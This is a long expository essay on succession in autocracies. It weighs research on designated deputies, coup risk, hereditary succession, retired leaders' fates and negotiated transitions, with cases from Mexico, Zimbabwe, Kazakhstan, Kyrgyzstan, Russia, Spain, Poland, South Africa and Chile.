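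Even a succession rule that works may prevent only some kinds of coup. In *Dictators beware!*, the political scientist Jun Koga Sudduth reports a study she wrote with Nam Kyu Kim that separates coups that replace the leader from coups that replace the whole ruling group. Parties and legislatures reduced the first kind but had no measurable effect on the second, which made up more than 62% of coups between 1946 and 2010. Sudduth and Kim did not study succession rules, but their reasoning applies to them. A promise about who will be the next president can satisfy a minister who hopes for the job or for a post under the successor, but it offers nothing to a colonel who wants to abolish the regime.

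### Do deputies make rulers secure, or do secure rulers name deputies?

Meng concludes that if deputies protect rulers from coups, the rulers most afraid of coups should be the most eager to have deputies. Some evidence supports this. African leaders who adopted succession procedures usually did so within their first year, when most were presumably still insecure.

Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, argues that a vice presidency is a valuable gift for an ally, but that it makes rivals of the deputy and some of those who wanted the post. A ruler who already controls the army can take these risks. A ruler who doesn't control it needs the support of many people at once, and a single office can win over only one of them and his followers.

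To test this, Sharman first estimated how likely a successful coup was in each of 2,400 country-years (one country in one year). The estimates came from a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 1,000. The trees used 23 characteristics, such as the leader's age, the size of the economy and whether there was a ruling party. When a country-year with a successful coup is compared with one without, the one with the coup has the higher estimate about 89% of the time.

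Sharman then compared each country with itself over time, using the 2,283 country-years with the necessary data. When the risk of a coup rose by 10 percentage points, the probability of having a vice president fell by 3.8 to 5.5 points. That is a considerable drop, since only 20% of the country-years had a vice president. The effect was in the same direction in four other statistical models.

The earlier findings may therefore be a selection effect, like the one among the strong and weak kings. By a rough calculation from Sharman's published figures, coup risk within a country was about two percentage points lower in years with a vice president than in years without one. The average risk across the whole sample was only 4%, so a selection effect of that size could account for much of the apparent protection.

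However, the same gap would appear if vice presidents did prevent coups, because a country would then be safer in the years when it had a vice president. Sharman's method partly guards against this explanation, since the random forest predicted coups from other conditions, without data on vice presidents. It does not rule the explanation out, because a deputy who calmed the elite might also have improved some of those conditions, such as economic growth.

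Sharman's example of El Salvador raises a different difficulty. The estimated risk of a coup there was negligible in 1975, 20% in 1979, 45% in 1980 and 11% in 1981. El Salvador had a vice president in 1975 and none for nearly all of 1980, which fits Sharman's argument. But the post was empty because officers had seized power in October 1979 and suspended it. Juntas often suspend constitutions and often rule in unstable times, so some of the correlation between coup risk and the lack of a vice president may come from plotters who abolished the office after they won, rather than from frightened rulers who declined to fill it.

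Coup risk also explains very little about why countries gain and lose vice presidents. It accounts for about 1% of the variation within countries in the simplest of Sharman's models. Rulers evidently have many other reasons to create the post, such as rewarding another party or ethnic group.

Sharman did not retest whether deputies reduce coups, and so calls the earlier findings potentially spurious without claiming to have refuted them. Those findings do look weaker now. Showing that a deputy protects a sitting ruler requires accounting for how secure the ruler already was, and only Frantz and Stein try to do this, using an instrument. The case that a rule helps once the ruler has gone is less exposed to this objection. Sharman appears to accept it, arguing in *Autocratic Succession and Access to Foreign Finance* (2024) that succession rules make a coup less likely when a vacancy occurs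 and also signal to lenders that the autocrat is secure.

### When a dictator dies in office

*When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) covers all 79 autocrats who died naturally in office between 1946 and 2012. Most of them had avoided naming a successor, yet fights rarely followed their deaths. The coordination problem that arises when a dictator dies without an agreed heir therefore seems less dangerous than theory suggests. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz summarise their results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die*.

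| | After a natural death in office | After other kinds of exit |
|---|---|---|
| Regime still in power one year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime still in power five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

The contrast between the columns is partly a matter of definition, since the other kinds of exit include coups themselves and revolts that aim to bring down the regime. The leaders who died in office had also ruled for longer, 16 years on average compared with seven for the others. By then their fiercest opponents had presumably won, fled or died. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain the calm in a similar way. They argue that the people around a dying dictator have chosen to support him up to that point and stand to lose their privileges if they fight among themselves.

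When a ruler dies without an agreed heir, the elite usually finds one quickly, but it does so less reliably where the ruler had weakened every other institution. Regimes collapsed after 22% of rulers' deaths in highly personalised dictatorships, which lack a strong party or military, compared with 6% in more institutionalised ones.

A transfer can also be peaceful without following the constitution. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, power should have passed to the chairman of the Senate, but it went to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, and nobody resisted. In Togo in 2005 and Chad in 2021, sons took over from their dead fathers although the constitution named someone else. The parliamentary leader who should have become president of Togo was abroad when the father died and could not get back into the country. Transfers that ignored the constitution were not always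 peaceful, and hundreds of people died in Togo's unrest over the next few months.

Assassinations are a harsher test because they leave no time to prepare. Iqbal and Zorn (2008) examined every assassination of a head of state between 1952 and 1997 and measured the unrest, instability and civil war that followed. The effect on instability was greatest where succession was informal and unregulated, which supports the view that a rule matters most at the moment of vacancy. However, countries with regulated succession often have stable governments in general, so the rule may not explain the difference. John F. Kennedy's vice president took over within hours of his murder in 1963, but few people would have expected a civil war in the United States even without a vice president.

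### Sons and parties

A ruling party might settle the succession without relying on the constitution. Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, asked when such parties choose the next leader and when the ruler's son inherits instead. He collected data on 258 autocrats since the Second World War who were not monarchs and had ruled for at least three years. In 22 of these cases, a son might have inherited power.

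Brownlee separated these cases by whether the party or the ruler came first. Where the ruler came first, five of the seven rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. Where the party came first, sons took over in three of 15 cases. Predicting that a son would take over only where the ruler came first gives the right outcome in 17 of the 22 cases, or 77%.

His explanation builds on Tullock's view that elites accept a ruler's son because they fear a leadership struggle. Elites that have already chosen a leader through a party know how to do it again and have little need for a son, while those that have never done so may prefer him as the one candidate everybody can identify. In Syria, Hafez al-Assad prepared his eldest son, Basil, who died in a car accident in 1994. Hafez then called home his second son, Bashar, who was training as an eye doctor in London, and spent his last years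 removing possible challengers. Bashar became president in July 2000.

The numbers are small, and a gap as large as Brownlee's would arise by chance about one time in twenty. He also left out Romania and Iraq, where Nicolae Ceaușescu and Saddam Hussein had each prepared a son to succeed him but fell before handing over power. Brownlee excluded these cases on the grounds that the plans for the sons did not cause the fathers' fall. But without them, his record of success covers only regimes that lasted until the handover.

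Egypt later went against the pattern. Hosni Mubarak had become heir apparent in 1975, three years before Anwar Sadat founded the ruling party, so by Brownlee's logic the elite should have been fairly willing to accept Mubarak's son Gamal. When mass protests broke out in 2011, the army let Mubarak fall, which ended Gamal's chances of succeeding him. According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, many observers think the plan for Gamal had already turned part of the elite against Mubarak.

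Meng disagrees with Brownlee about how much parties matter. She points out that autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87% of the time between 1946 and 2008, so simply having one can't explain why some transfers went well and others badly. Guinea's ruling party vanished within days of its leader's death. In her African data, constitutional rules and a clear successor predicted repeated successions whether or not the regime had a long-standing party. Meng also considers hereditary succession too rare to be a general solution. Brownlee's data support this view, since sons took over in only eight of the 22 cases he analysed.

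Much of this dispute comes from asking different questions. Brownlee asked who takes over, and Meng asked whether the transfer is peaceful and the regime survives it. A party could easily decide who takes over without affecting either of Meng's outcomes. The two scholars also measure parties differently. Brownlee singles out parties that existed independently of the ruler, while a count of all ruling parties includes many that existed mainly to praise him.

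Brownlee and Meng disagree over whether an old, established party makes a transfer safer. Brownlee's account suggests that it should, because such a party gives the elite a tested way to choose a successor. Meng found no benefit. Institutionalised regimes rarely collapse after leaders' deaths, which supports Brownlee, but Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's category also includes regimes with a politically strong army, so the low rate of collapse can't be credited to parties alone. A party's age may be a poor guide to its strength, since a party can exist for thirty years under one man and never make a decision without him.

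### Mexico's late choice

Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) combined a strong party with a strict term limit. A president served one six-year term and never ran again, so ambitious politicians knew when he would leave. He chose his own successor, by a custom Mexicans called the *dedazo*, or tap of the finger. According to Sharman, this system produced 11 peaceful transfers from 1934 until the PRI lost the presidency in 2000.

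The president picked his successor from his cabinet and waited as long as he could to announce his choice. Until then, whatever he privately intended, he made it appear that three or four ministers were in the running, so each had a reason to serve him well and no reason to rebel. When he told the party, it organised behind the chosen man before the losers could act.

The delay reduced two dangers. The heir had little more than a year to gather followers while the president still ruled, so the middle phase of suspicion in Zhou's model had little time to develop. The rejected ministers had no reason to plot until the party already backed the winner. Frantz and Stein's argument about patience also applies, though in Mexico uncertainty kept several people patient, whereas a named deputy would have satisfied only one man and his friends.

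The custom depended on other arrangements that few dictators would accept. A late choice is safe only if the president survives his term and leaves when it ends. A president who died in his third year would have left several equal candidates and no heir. The losers did not always accept the outcome. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, who objected to the way the party chose its candidate, broke with the PRI and ran against it in 1988. In March 1994 a gunman murdered Luis Donaldo Colosio, President Carlos Salinas's chosen candidate, and Salinas had to pick another. The courts convicted the gunman, but many Mexicans have never believed that he acted alone, and if a rival faction was involved, that transfer was violent.

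### Zimbabwe in 2017

Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe also kept his potential successors uncertain, but he set no date for his own departure. He became executive president in 1987 under a constitutional amendment that also created a vice president. Sharman cites him as a ruler secure enough to have a deputy, because he had just forced the main opposition party to merge with his own and controlled appointments to the army, police and civil service. A second vice presidency followed in 1990 and went to leaders of the absorbed party for more than twenty years.

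From 2004 Mugabe used the first vice presidency to balance rivals. He gave it to Joice Mujuru and kept his protégé Emmerson Mnangagwa as a competing candidate outside the post. In 2014 he dismissed Mujuru, promoted Mnangagwa and began to build up his wife, Grace, as the new competitor. Mugabe put the person he trusted less in the vice presidency, so he was not relying on his deputy to protect him.

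In November 2017 Mugabe, who was 93, dismissed Mnangagwa to clear the way for Grace. The commander of the armed forces publicly demanded an end to purges of independence war veterans, and within days soldiers confined Mugabe to his house. He resigned on 21 November, and Mnangagwa became president three days later.

Sharman reads this as a case of too much certainty. Both factions could hope to win while the contest was open, but once Mugabe had settled it, a coup was Mnangagwa's only remaining route to power. The generals had similar reasons, since they could expect to lose their positions under Grace.

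But Mnangagwa also resembles the heir in Zhou's model whom a ruler strips of his title too late. By the time Mugabe dismissed him, he had old allies in the army and had been vice president for almost three years, which made him the natural successor. If Mugabe had named Grace years earlier and kept Mnangagwa out of the vice presidency, the army might have had no obvious candidate to replace Mugabe, but it might also have moved sooner. The constitution did little to restrain anyone, because Mugabe could dismiss his deputy at will and the army could reverse the dismissal by force.

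### How North Korea's rulers prepared their heirs

A deputy who is strong enough to succeed a ruler can also threaten him, a problem Mugabe never solved. The Kim family of North Korea, however, has passed power from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011. Goldring and Ward (2025) argue in *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond* that the fathers managed this by choosing carefully who would support the heir.

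A dictator's closest colleagues are poor allies for his son because they have their own followers, may think themselves better qualified, and will remember the son as a boy. Goldring and Ward find that a personalist ruler therefore helps build a separate group of supporters for his heir from outside the inner circle. Once in power, the heir governs through this group while he pushes his father's old colleagues aside. He then turns on members of his own group as well, to keep any of them from becoming too strong.

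This is one answer to Meng's problem of giving the successor a power base without endangering the ruler. Officials from outside the inner circle probably can't overthrow the father while he lives, and they have good reason to support the son, since the old guard would have little use for them. The arrangement is harsh on nearly everyone who helps with it. Jang Song-thaek, Kim Jong-un's uncle, was one of North Korea's most powerful men under Kim Jong-il and was widely seen as the young ruler's guide. Kim Jong-un had him executed in December 2013, two years after taking power.

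Goldring and Ward base their argument on evidence from inside North Korea and add short comparisons with China, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. This evidence can show how the method worked for the Kims, but two successions in one family are too few to establish how often it would work elsewhere. The Kims also had advantages that few rulers have, including an official cult of the family and exceptionally thorough surveillance of the elite.

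### Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli air strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. He had no official deputy. The constitution assigns the leader's powers to a council of three officials until the Assembly of Experts, an elected body of clerics, chooses a replacement. The council took over, and in early March the Assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba.

This agrees with Iqbal and Zorn's finding that a regulated succession limits the turmoil after an assassination. The procedure named no successor in advance, so Khamenei had avoided the crown-prince problem, yet the elite still knew who would make the choice. No coup accompanied the handover. The attack may also have helped prevent one, because a faction that seized power would have inherited a war with two much stronger enemies. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general stays loyal for the same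 reason.

Brownlee's pattern fits less well because the Assembly had already chosen one leader, Khamenei himself, and an elite with that experience should have had little need to turn to a leader's son. However, Iran had no ruling party, so the case falls somewhat outside his categories. Mojtaba also had long-standing ties to the Revolutionary Guards, the most powerful armed force in the country. Meng would expect a successor with that backing to be hard to challenge, whoever his father was.

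## What happens to leaders who hand power to a chosen successor

In a managed succession, the outgoing leader picks his successor, plans the transfer, and usually lives to see the result. *In the Shadows of Great Men* (Jiang, Xi and Xie, 2024) counts 472 changes of leader in autocracies between 1950 and 2019. In 181 of them (38%), the old leader left alive and more or less by consent.

After a handover, the old leader depends for his safety on a protégé whose career he used to control, because the protégé now commands the police and the prosecutors. The new leader can abandon the old one's policies, dismiss his appointees or put his children on trial. He may have promised not to, but, as Jiang and colleagues point out, there is usually nobody outside who can hold him to it. This is the same commitment problem that exists between a ruler and his heir, except that the ruler has now also given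 up his office.

Patrons try to protect themselves by choosing someone loyal, but years of loyal service reveal little about how a man will behave as president. Suppose a patron has ten possible successors, of whom four are grateful to him and six would turn on him if they stood to gain. While he controls their careers, all ten have good reason to obey him, and they do. After watching them for twenty years, he still has only a 40% chance of picking a grateful one.

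Even sincere gratitude comes under strain. The patron's old allies hold posts the new leader wants for his own people, and officials who dislike his decisions can appeal to the patron. The public may also blame the new leader for the patron's record.

Many retiring leaders keep some power. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore created an advisory post for himself before he stepped down as prime minister in 1990. When Julius Nyerere of Tanzania stepped down, officers throughout the army and security services owed him their careers. Deng Xiaoping of China went further and groomed younger men to follow his immediate successor, who then had to expect to hand power one day to someone closer to Deng than to himself.

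### How often retired leaders are punished

Leaders who leave office by the rules mostly come to no harm, unlike those removed irregularly. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that about 8% of leaders who left by the rules between 1919 and 2003 suffered exile, prison or death.

The 8% figure is a poor guide to managed succession in autocracies, because the 1,319 regular exits include democratic leaders who lost elections or reached the end of their terms. Democratic Audit (2016) reports that 6.5% of rulers who left power in non-Western countries since 1989 went to jail and 2% were killed, but these figures also mix chosen handovers with lost elections and coups.

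Goemans's figure also covers only a leader's first year out of office, and patrons and protégés often take longer to fall out. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan lost his remaining power 34 months after he resigned. In Kyrgyzstan, police arrested Almazbek Atambayev 20 months after his term ended. Under Goemans's one-year rule, both men count as unpunished. The data leave out leaders' relatives and allies, whom a new leader can attack at less risk.

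### Kazakhstan from 2019 to 2026

Nazarbayev had run Kazakhstan since 1989, when it was still a Soviet republic. *Managed leadership succession in Kazakhstan* (Silvan, 2020) traces how Nazarbayev spent the following decades collecting powers he would keep after leaving the presidency. A 2000 law gave him lifelong seats on the Security Council and the Constitutional Council. In 2010 parliament named him Elbasy, or leader of the nation, and granted him and his family immunity from prosecution. He considered passing the presidency to a daughter or son-in-law but dropped the idea. In 2017 he changed the constitution to move some of the president's powers to ministers and parliament, which weakened the office he was about to leave.

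Events in neighbouring Uzbekistan gave him a reason to plan. After Islam Karimov died without a public heir, according to ECFR's *Kazakh lessons for authoritarian leaders*, his associates lost their positions, and his relatives lost their property and had to emigrate. (Karimov's elder daughter was already under investigation while he was alive, so his death does not explain all of the family's troubles.)

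Nazarbayev resigned in March 2019. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, a career diplomat and speaker of the Senate, became president and won an election in June with 71% of the vote. Nazarbayev remained leader of the ruling party and chairman of the Security Council, a post he had been given for life. His daughter Dariga replaced Tokayev as speaker, which put her next in line for the presidency. Chatham House described Tokayev at the time as "effectively one half of a duopoly".

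Tokayev and Nazarbayev then tested each other. In October 2019 Tokayev ordered a corruption investigation into a $1.5 billion light rail project, which threatened members of Nazarbayev's circle. The next day he signed a decree that gave Nazarbayev a veto over appointments to the security service, the prosecutor-general's office, the presidential administration and the regional governorships. In May 2020 Tokayev dismissed Dariga as speaker. During 2021 Nazarbayev gave up one of his lesser posts and agreed to hand over the party, so he was already slowly withdrawing when the crisis came.

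On 2 January 2022, people in the western oil town of Zhanaozen protested against a sharp rise in the price of gas, which many Kazakhs use as car fuel. The protests spread across the country within days and turned violent in Almaty, the largest city, where crowds set fire to the city hall and seized the airport. On 5 January Tokayev accepted the government's resignation, replaced Nazarbayev as head of the Security Council and asked a Russian-led military alliance for troops. Two days later he said he had ordered his forces to shoot without warning. By the official count, 238 people died in the unrest.

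Tokayev then dismantled what was left of his patron's power. The authorities arrested Karim Massimov, the head of the security service and twice Nazarbayev's prime minister, and a court later sentenced him to 18 years for treason. Within two weeks, three of Nazarbayev's sons-in-law had left top posts at state energy companies and the national business lobby. One of his nephews went to prison for embezzlement. A referendum in June 2022 removed Nazarbayev's privileges from the constitution. StanRadar's *Степь развенчивает «культ личности»* (2026) reports that early in 2023 Tokayev repealed the law on the Elbasy, with its lifelong guarantees.

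The process was still going on in August 2026, when Tokayev took away Nazarbayev's lifelong right to address citizens and state bodies on foreign policy. But nobody has charged Nazarbayev himself. In June 2026, his spokesman said that Nazarbayev no longer belonged to the party he had founded, according to Radio Azattyq's *Пресс-секретарь экс-президента Казахстана*. In October, according to Radio Azattyq's *Токаев*, Tokayev praised Nazarbayev's "huge contribution" and said that his name would never be forgotten.

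Tokayev has meanwhile become less constrained. A new constitution came into force on 1 July 2026, and he asked the Constitutional Court whether time served under the old one counted towards its term limits. The court ruled that it did not. According to Radio Azattyq's *Токаев может баллотироваться на новый президентский срок*, he could therefore stay in office until 2036, although people had expected his current term, which ends in 2029, to be his last.

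### What caused the violence in January 2022

One explanation is that the succession plan itself caused the conflict, because it left Kazakhstan with two centres of power and an ambitious president, Tokayev, who had reason to want sole control. Officials who owed their posts to Nazarbayev could not be sure whose orders they would be following in a year, so the elite split, and a protest about fuel became a fight over who ruled. The evidence comes largely from interviews with more than 15 informants, who spoke after Tokayev had won and may have seen the conflict as more inevitable than it was.

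The plan cannot explain why the protests began. Silvan (2022), in *Leadership successions in Central Asia*, attributes them to prices and to anger at a corrupt and nepotistic regime, but thinks that conflict between Tokayev and Nazarbayev's circle "most likely played a decisive role" in their escalation. Yalcin also argues that economic grievances do not explain violence on this scale.

Tokayev's government called the events an attempted coup. The court tried Massimov behind closed doors, so outsiders cannot test that claim, and Tokayev had an obvious motive for making it, since a plot justified a purge. The violence may also have been unplanned, because looting can break out when police lose control of a large city. Whether Massimov plotted, hesitated or was merely incompetent, divisions within the elite still seem likely to have made matters worse, because one of Nazarbayev's closest allies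 ran the security service that should have contained the unrest.

### When successors turn on their patrons

*Ungrateful Successors* (Karibayeva, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at George Washington University, examines the danger that successors pose to their predecessors. Karibayeva compiled data on 1,272 authoritarian successions between 1946 and 2025 and added case studies from the former Soviet Union and Africa. She argues that a new leader always dislikes sharing authority with an active predecessor, but turns on him only when the new leader's own legitimacy is in crisis. What the new leader then does depends on which of them has the stronger organisation at that moment.

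Suppose a new president has a 70% chance of winning if he moves against his patron, and would lose his office, worth 6 to him, if he failed. In quiet times winning is worth only 2, because he is already fairly comfortable. His expected gain is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4, so he leaves the patron alone. Then protesters fill the streets and blame the patron. Winning is now worth 5, because sacrificing the patron would save the president's own position. The expected gain rises to 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.7, so he attacks. If the patron had stronger allies and the president's chance of winning were only 50%, the expected gain would be −0.5 even in the crisis, and he would still leave the patron alone.

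Kazakhstan fits this well. Tokayev tolerated Nazarbayev for almost three years, turned on him within days of the unrest, and could call on Russian troops when he was unsure of his own security service. But Kazakhstan is one of the cases Karibayeva studied, so it is not an independent test.

Angola is a harder case for the theory. José Eduardo dos Santos gave up the presidency in September 2017 but stayed on as leader of the ruling party. Within two months, his chosen successor, João Lourenço, dismissed dos Santos's daughter Isabel as head of the state oil company. The economy had been weak since oil prices fell in 2014. This could count as a legitimacy crisis, but many autocracies have weak economies at any given time. Unless "crisis" is defined in advance, it will be too easy to find one after every purge.

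### Retired leaders as a restraint on the new one

Jiang and colleagues reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that influential retired leaders restrain their successors. When other members of the elite fear that a new leader is taking too much power, a respected predecessor can unite them against him. In Mexico, for example, President Miguel Alemán considered breaking the rule against second terms. Former president Lázaro Cárdenas rallied discontented members of the ruling party behind another candidate, and Alemán backed down.

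To test this across countries, they measured a leader's power using Google's digitised collection of publications. They divided the number of publications that mentioned the leader in a given year by the number that mentioned the country's most prominent other living politician, leaving out former leaders. The average ratio was about 3. The measure is crude, since publications also mention people because of scandals, but it tracks experts' assessments of politicians' power and how long leaders last.

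They then compared each leader before and after his most powerful predecessor died. Most of these deaths were natural, so their timing should have little to do with the new leader's strength. Because each comparison follows the same man, it also addresses the concern that strong patrons simply pick weak successors.

A living predecessor of average strength reduced the new leader's power by about 17% of a standard deviation in the first year and about 25% over five years. This seems to have happened mainly through appointments. When the predecessor was one standard deviation stronger, the share of ministers whom the new leader had brought into the cabinet was 6.6 percentage points lower. Predecessors who were already dead or came from a different regime had no comparable effect.

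Weaker leaders also face more coups. Jiang and colleagues estimate that an average living predecessor raises the yearly risk of a coup attempt from 5.2% to about 6%. They get this rough figure by multiplying the predecessor's effect on the leader's power by the general correlation between power and coups, which may not be causal.

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different people. A lingering patron protects the jobs of the rest of the elite, because the new leader cannot dismiss them at will. But this leaves the new leader with less power, which gives him a motive to get rid of the patron when he can. Staying on may therefore fail to protect the patron, even if that was his reason for doing it.

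How long a retired leader can keep his influence seems to depend on the regime. Jiang and colleagues found the largest effect in party-based regimes and almost none in personalist ones, where few institutions stand between the ruler and the state. A party gives a retired leader committees and established procedures to work through. Nazarbayev had a party too, but it had existed largely to support him, and it accepted Tokayev as its chairman in January 2022 without resistance.

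The method cannot show directly when a predecessor who restrains his successor becomes a target. The main analysis measures a predecessor's strength as his average power while he ruled and keeps it fixed until he dies. A former president therefore counts as equally strong whether he is in prison or chairing the Security Council. Letting his strength fade with time gave similar results, but a purge removes power much more suddenly.

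Over the generations, leaders may also become less able to restrain their successors. If a strong predecessor holds a leader back throughout his term, that leader retires with few followers and cannot restrain his own successor. On Jiang and colleagues' index of power in office, Nyerere averaged 2.08, while Hu Jintao, who led China until 2012, averaged only 0.83. They attribute Xi Jinping's rapid rise to dominance after 2012 largely to Hu's weakness.

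### Staying on in Kyrgyzstan, leaving in Russia

If lingering is what puts patrons in danger, those who withdraw completely should be safer. Some well-known handovers support this, though Singapore does not.

| Handover | Patron's role afterwards | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 1990 | Stayed in the cabinet until 2011 | Kept his influence and died a free man |
| Russia, 1999 | Withdrew from politics | Kept his immunity and died a free man |
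| Angola, 2017 | Led the ruling party for another year | Prosecutors pursued two of his children |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2017 | Tried to rule from behind the scenes | Went to prison |
| Kazakhstan, 2019 | Kept a veto and several posts | Lost them all, and allies went to prison |

Kyrgyzstan's constitution allowed President Atambayev a single six-year term. According to Silvan, he chose Sooronbay Jeenbekov, who seemed loyal and unambitious, as his successor and planned to keep running the country through him. Atambayev put supporters in key offices, had the constitution amended to suit his plans and kept control of popular media.

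Almazbek Atambayev and Sooronbay Jeenbekov, his chosen successor as president of Kyrgyzstan, fell out within months of what looked like a peaceful handover in November 2017, because Jeenbekov refused to take orders from him. Atambayev attacked Jeenbekov in the media and declared their party in opposition to him. Jeenbekov dismissed Atambayev's appointees and built up his own faction inside the party. When Atambayev organised rallies, parliament stripped him of his immunity. In August 2019 special forces stormed his compound, his supporters fought back, and an officer died before Atambayev surrendered. In 2020 a court sentenced him to 11 years in prison for corruption.

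Jeenbekov won the struggle with Atambayev, but protests over a disputed parliamentary election forced him from office in October 2020. The crowds also briefly freed Atambayev from prison. The two men had divided the party that brought them both to power, which probably weakened Jeenbekov as well as his patron.

On 31 December 1999, Boris Yeltsin resigned as president of Russia in favour of his prime minister, Vladimir Putin. The same day, Putin signed a decree that gave Yeltsin immunity from prosecution, a pension and bodyguards. This was an exit guarantee, a promise of safety, money, office or immunity to someone who gives up power. The immunity was valuable because investigators were looking into bribery over contracts to renovate the Kremlin. Yeltsin publicly objected when Putin restored the music of the Soviet anthem, but he built no faction and sought no office. He died in 2007 and received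 a state funeral.

Boris Berezovsky, a businessman who had helped Putin to power, stayed in politics and opposed Putin's plans in 2000. That August, his television channel criticised Putin's handling of the sinking of the submarine *Kursk*. Putin publicly blamed media owners for the decay of the armed forces, and Berezovsky left the country that autumn and never returned. Putin's first serious embarrassment as president thus led to trouble for the backer who was still in politics but not for the one who had left it, much as Karibayeva would predict.

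But Yeltsin was also ill and deeply unpopular, and had little power left. Putin was popular and the economy was growing, so he seldom needed anyone to blame. Yeltsin's withdrawal, his weakness and Putin's good fortune could each have kept Yeltsin safe, and this case cannot show which of them did.

The immunity itself doesn't explain much either. Atambayev had immunity until parliament removed it, and Nazarbayev's ended with the law on the Elbasy, yet only Atambayev went to prison. A legal guarantee lasts only as long as the successor or his parliament chooses to keep it. A retired leader can do little to enforce it, but a regime that still has the army's support when it negotiates its exit may be able to enforce its amnesty for years.

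## Regimes that negotiated their own replacement

A leader who retires in favour of a protégé at least leaves his own side in charge. When a regime gives way to its former opponents, everyone from the dictator down to judges and police sergeants is in danger. The opponents can offer exit guarantees, but these have the same commitment problem as a protégé's promises. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) adds that democracy may bring parties to power that took no part in the talks and have even less reason to honour the terms.

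In *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, Przeworski (2014) recalls telling a Polish communist reformer that his party would lose a competitive election. The reformer replied that winning or losing mattered less than "what we would lose".

### When a safe exit is worth more than a fight

A ruling group should hand over power if the value of a safe exit, multiplied by the chance that its opponents will keep their promise, exceeds the expected value of fighting.

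Suppose a safe exit is worth 60 to the group, and keeping power by force is worth 80 after subtracting the losses from fighting. A lost fight or a broken promise leads to prison or death, which is worth 0. If the group has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40. If it sees a 70% chance that the promise of a safe exit will be kept, leaving is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42, so it leaves. One vengeful speech by an opposition leader could lower that estimate to 65%, which would reduce the value of leaving to 39, and the group would fight.

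The opponents can save the deal by raising the value of a safe exit to 65, which makes leaving worth about 42 even at the lower level of trust. The deal also survives if the regime's military prospects worsen. If the regime has a 40% chance of winning, fighting is worth only 32, and any trust above 53% is enough to make leaving the better choice. But a regime too weak to fight is also too weak to punish a broken promise, so it has less reason to trust the offer.

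The calculation treats the group as one person, but its members have different prospects. A finance minister may have a bank job waiting, while an interrogator has only the promise to rely on. The interrogator therefore has a motive to wreck the talks, and can do so easily if a single atrocity would destroy the small margin of trust on which the deal depends.

### Spain and Poland

Franco had chosen Juan Carlos to preserve his regime. In July 1976 the new king appointed Adolfo Suárez as prime minister. Suárez had run the only legal political organisation, and many officials regarded him as one of their own. That November Franco's parliament voted 425 to 59 for a law replacing it with an elected parliament. The opposition dropped its demands for a provisional government and a purge of the army and police, and the Communists accepted the monarchy. In October 1977 the newly elected parliament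 passed an amnesty that freed the regime's prisoners and protected its police from prosecution.

The army, whose officers had made their careers under Franco, could have punished a breach of the terms of Spain's transition, but it was also the main threat to the new order. In February 1981 a group of officers took parliament hostage. The king appeared on television in uniform and told the army to defend the constitution, and the coup collapsed within a day.

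Poland's communists relied on reserved seats when they negotiated with Solidarity, the banned trade union that led the opposition. In April 1989 the two sides agreed to hold an election in which the communists and their allies would keep 65% of the seats in the lower house. Solidarity could compete for the remaining 35% and for a new Senate. Solidarity also tacitly accepted that General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the party leader, would become president.

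The guarantee failed within five months. Solidarity won every lower-house seat open to it and 99 of the 100 in the Senate, and two small parties that had obeyed the communists for forty years changed sides. By September Poland had a non-communist prime minister. The communists kept the ministries of defence and the interior for a time, so they could still have resisted. But Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not help them, which, in the example's terms, lowered the value of fighting.

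Losing was also less harmful than the reformer had feared. The former communists reorganised as a social democratic party and won the election of 1993. Prosecutors pursued Jaruzelski for imposing martial law in 1981, but he died in 2014 without a conviction.

### South Africa and Chile

In February 1990 South Africa's white government lifted its ban on the African National Congress (ANC) and released Nelson Mandela. In return for the end of white rule, the ANC agreed to share the cabinet for five years, to protect property and to accept a "sunset clause" that kept soldiers, police and civil servants, most of them white, in their jobs for a fixed period. The ANC refused a general amnesty, but people who had committed political crimes could apply for amnesty individually if they told the whole truth.

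Each side could hurt the other for breaking the agreement, since the government still commanded the army and the ANC could call strikes that paralysed the economy. The two sides also created a constitutional court to check the final constitution against principles they had agreed in advance, and in 1996 the judges sent the first draft back.

In Chile, General Augusto Pinochet's military regime wrote the rules for the transition alone. Its 1980 constitution scheduled a plebiscite on whether he should rule for another eight years, and in October 1988 he lost by 56% to 44%. He reportedly asked the other commanders for emergency powers that night, and they refused. The opposition accepted the constitution with some amendments, although the document allowed Pinochet to command the army until 1998 and then become a senator for life. An amnesty from 1978 covered the worst years of killing.

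Chile's voting system protected Pinochet's civilian allies. Each district elected two members, and a list could take both seats only by winning more than twice as many votes as its nearest rival. In a two-way contest, a list with just over a third of the vote was therefore guaranteed one of the two seats. In 1989 the right won 34% of the votes and 40% of the seats in the lower house. Its elected members, together with the senators the outgoing regime had appointed, were enough to block constitutional change.

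Pinochet enforced the bargain himself. He put troops on alert in 1990 and again in 1993, when investigators were looking into army payments to his son. The government later had the case shelved.

### Romania, and the number of dead

Romania's Nicolae Ceaușescu did not negotiate. In December 1989 his forces fired on protesters in Timișoara, the army changed sides within a week, and a firing squad shot him and his wife on Christmas Day. About 1,100 people died, roughly 85% of them after he fled the capital, when soldiers and armed civilians shot at supposed loyalists and often at one another.

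The contrast between Poland and Romania is weak evidence that negotiation saved lives, because regimes and oppositions that can bargain are probably less likely to fight anyway. Poland's opposition had a known leader and millions of former members, while Ceaușescu's police had left Romania with almost no organisation that could have signed an agreement or made its followers respect one.

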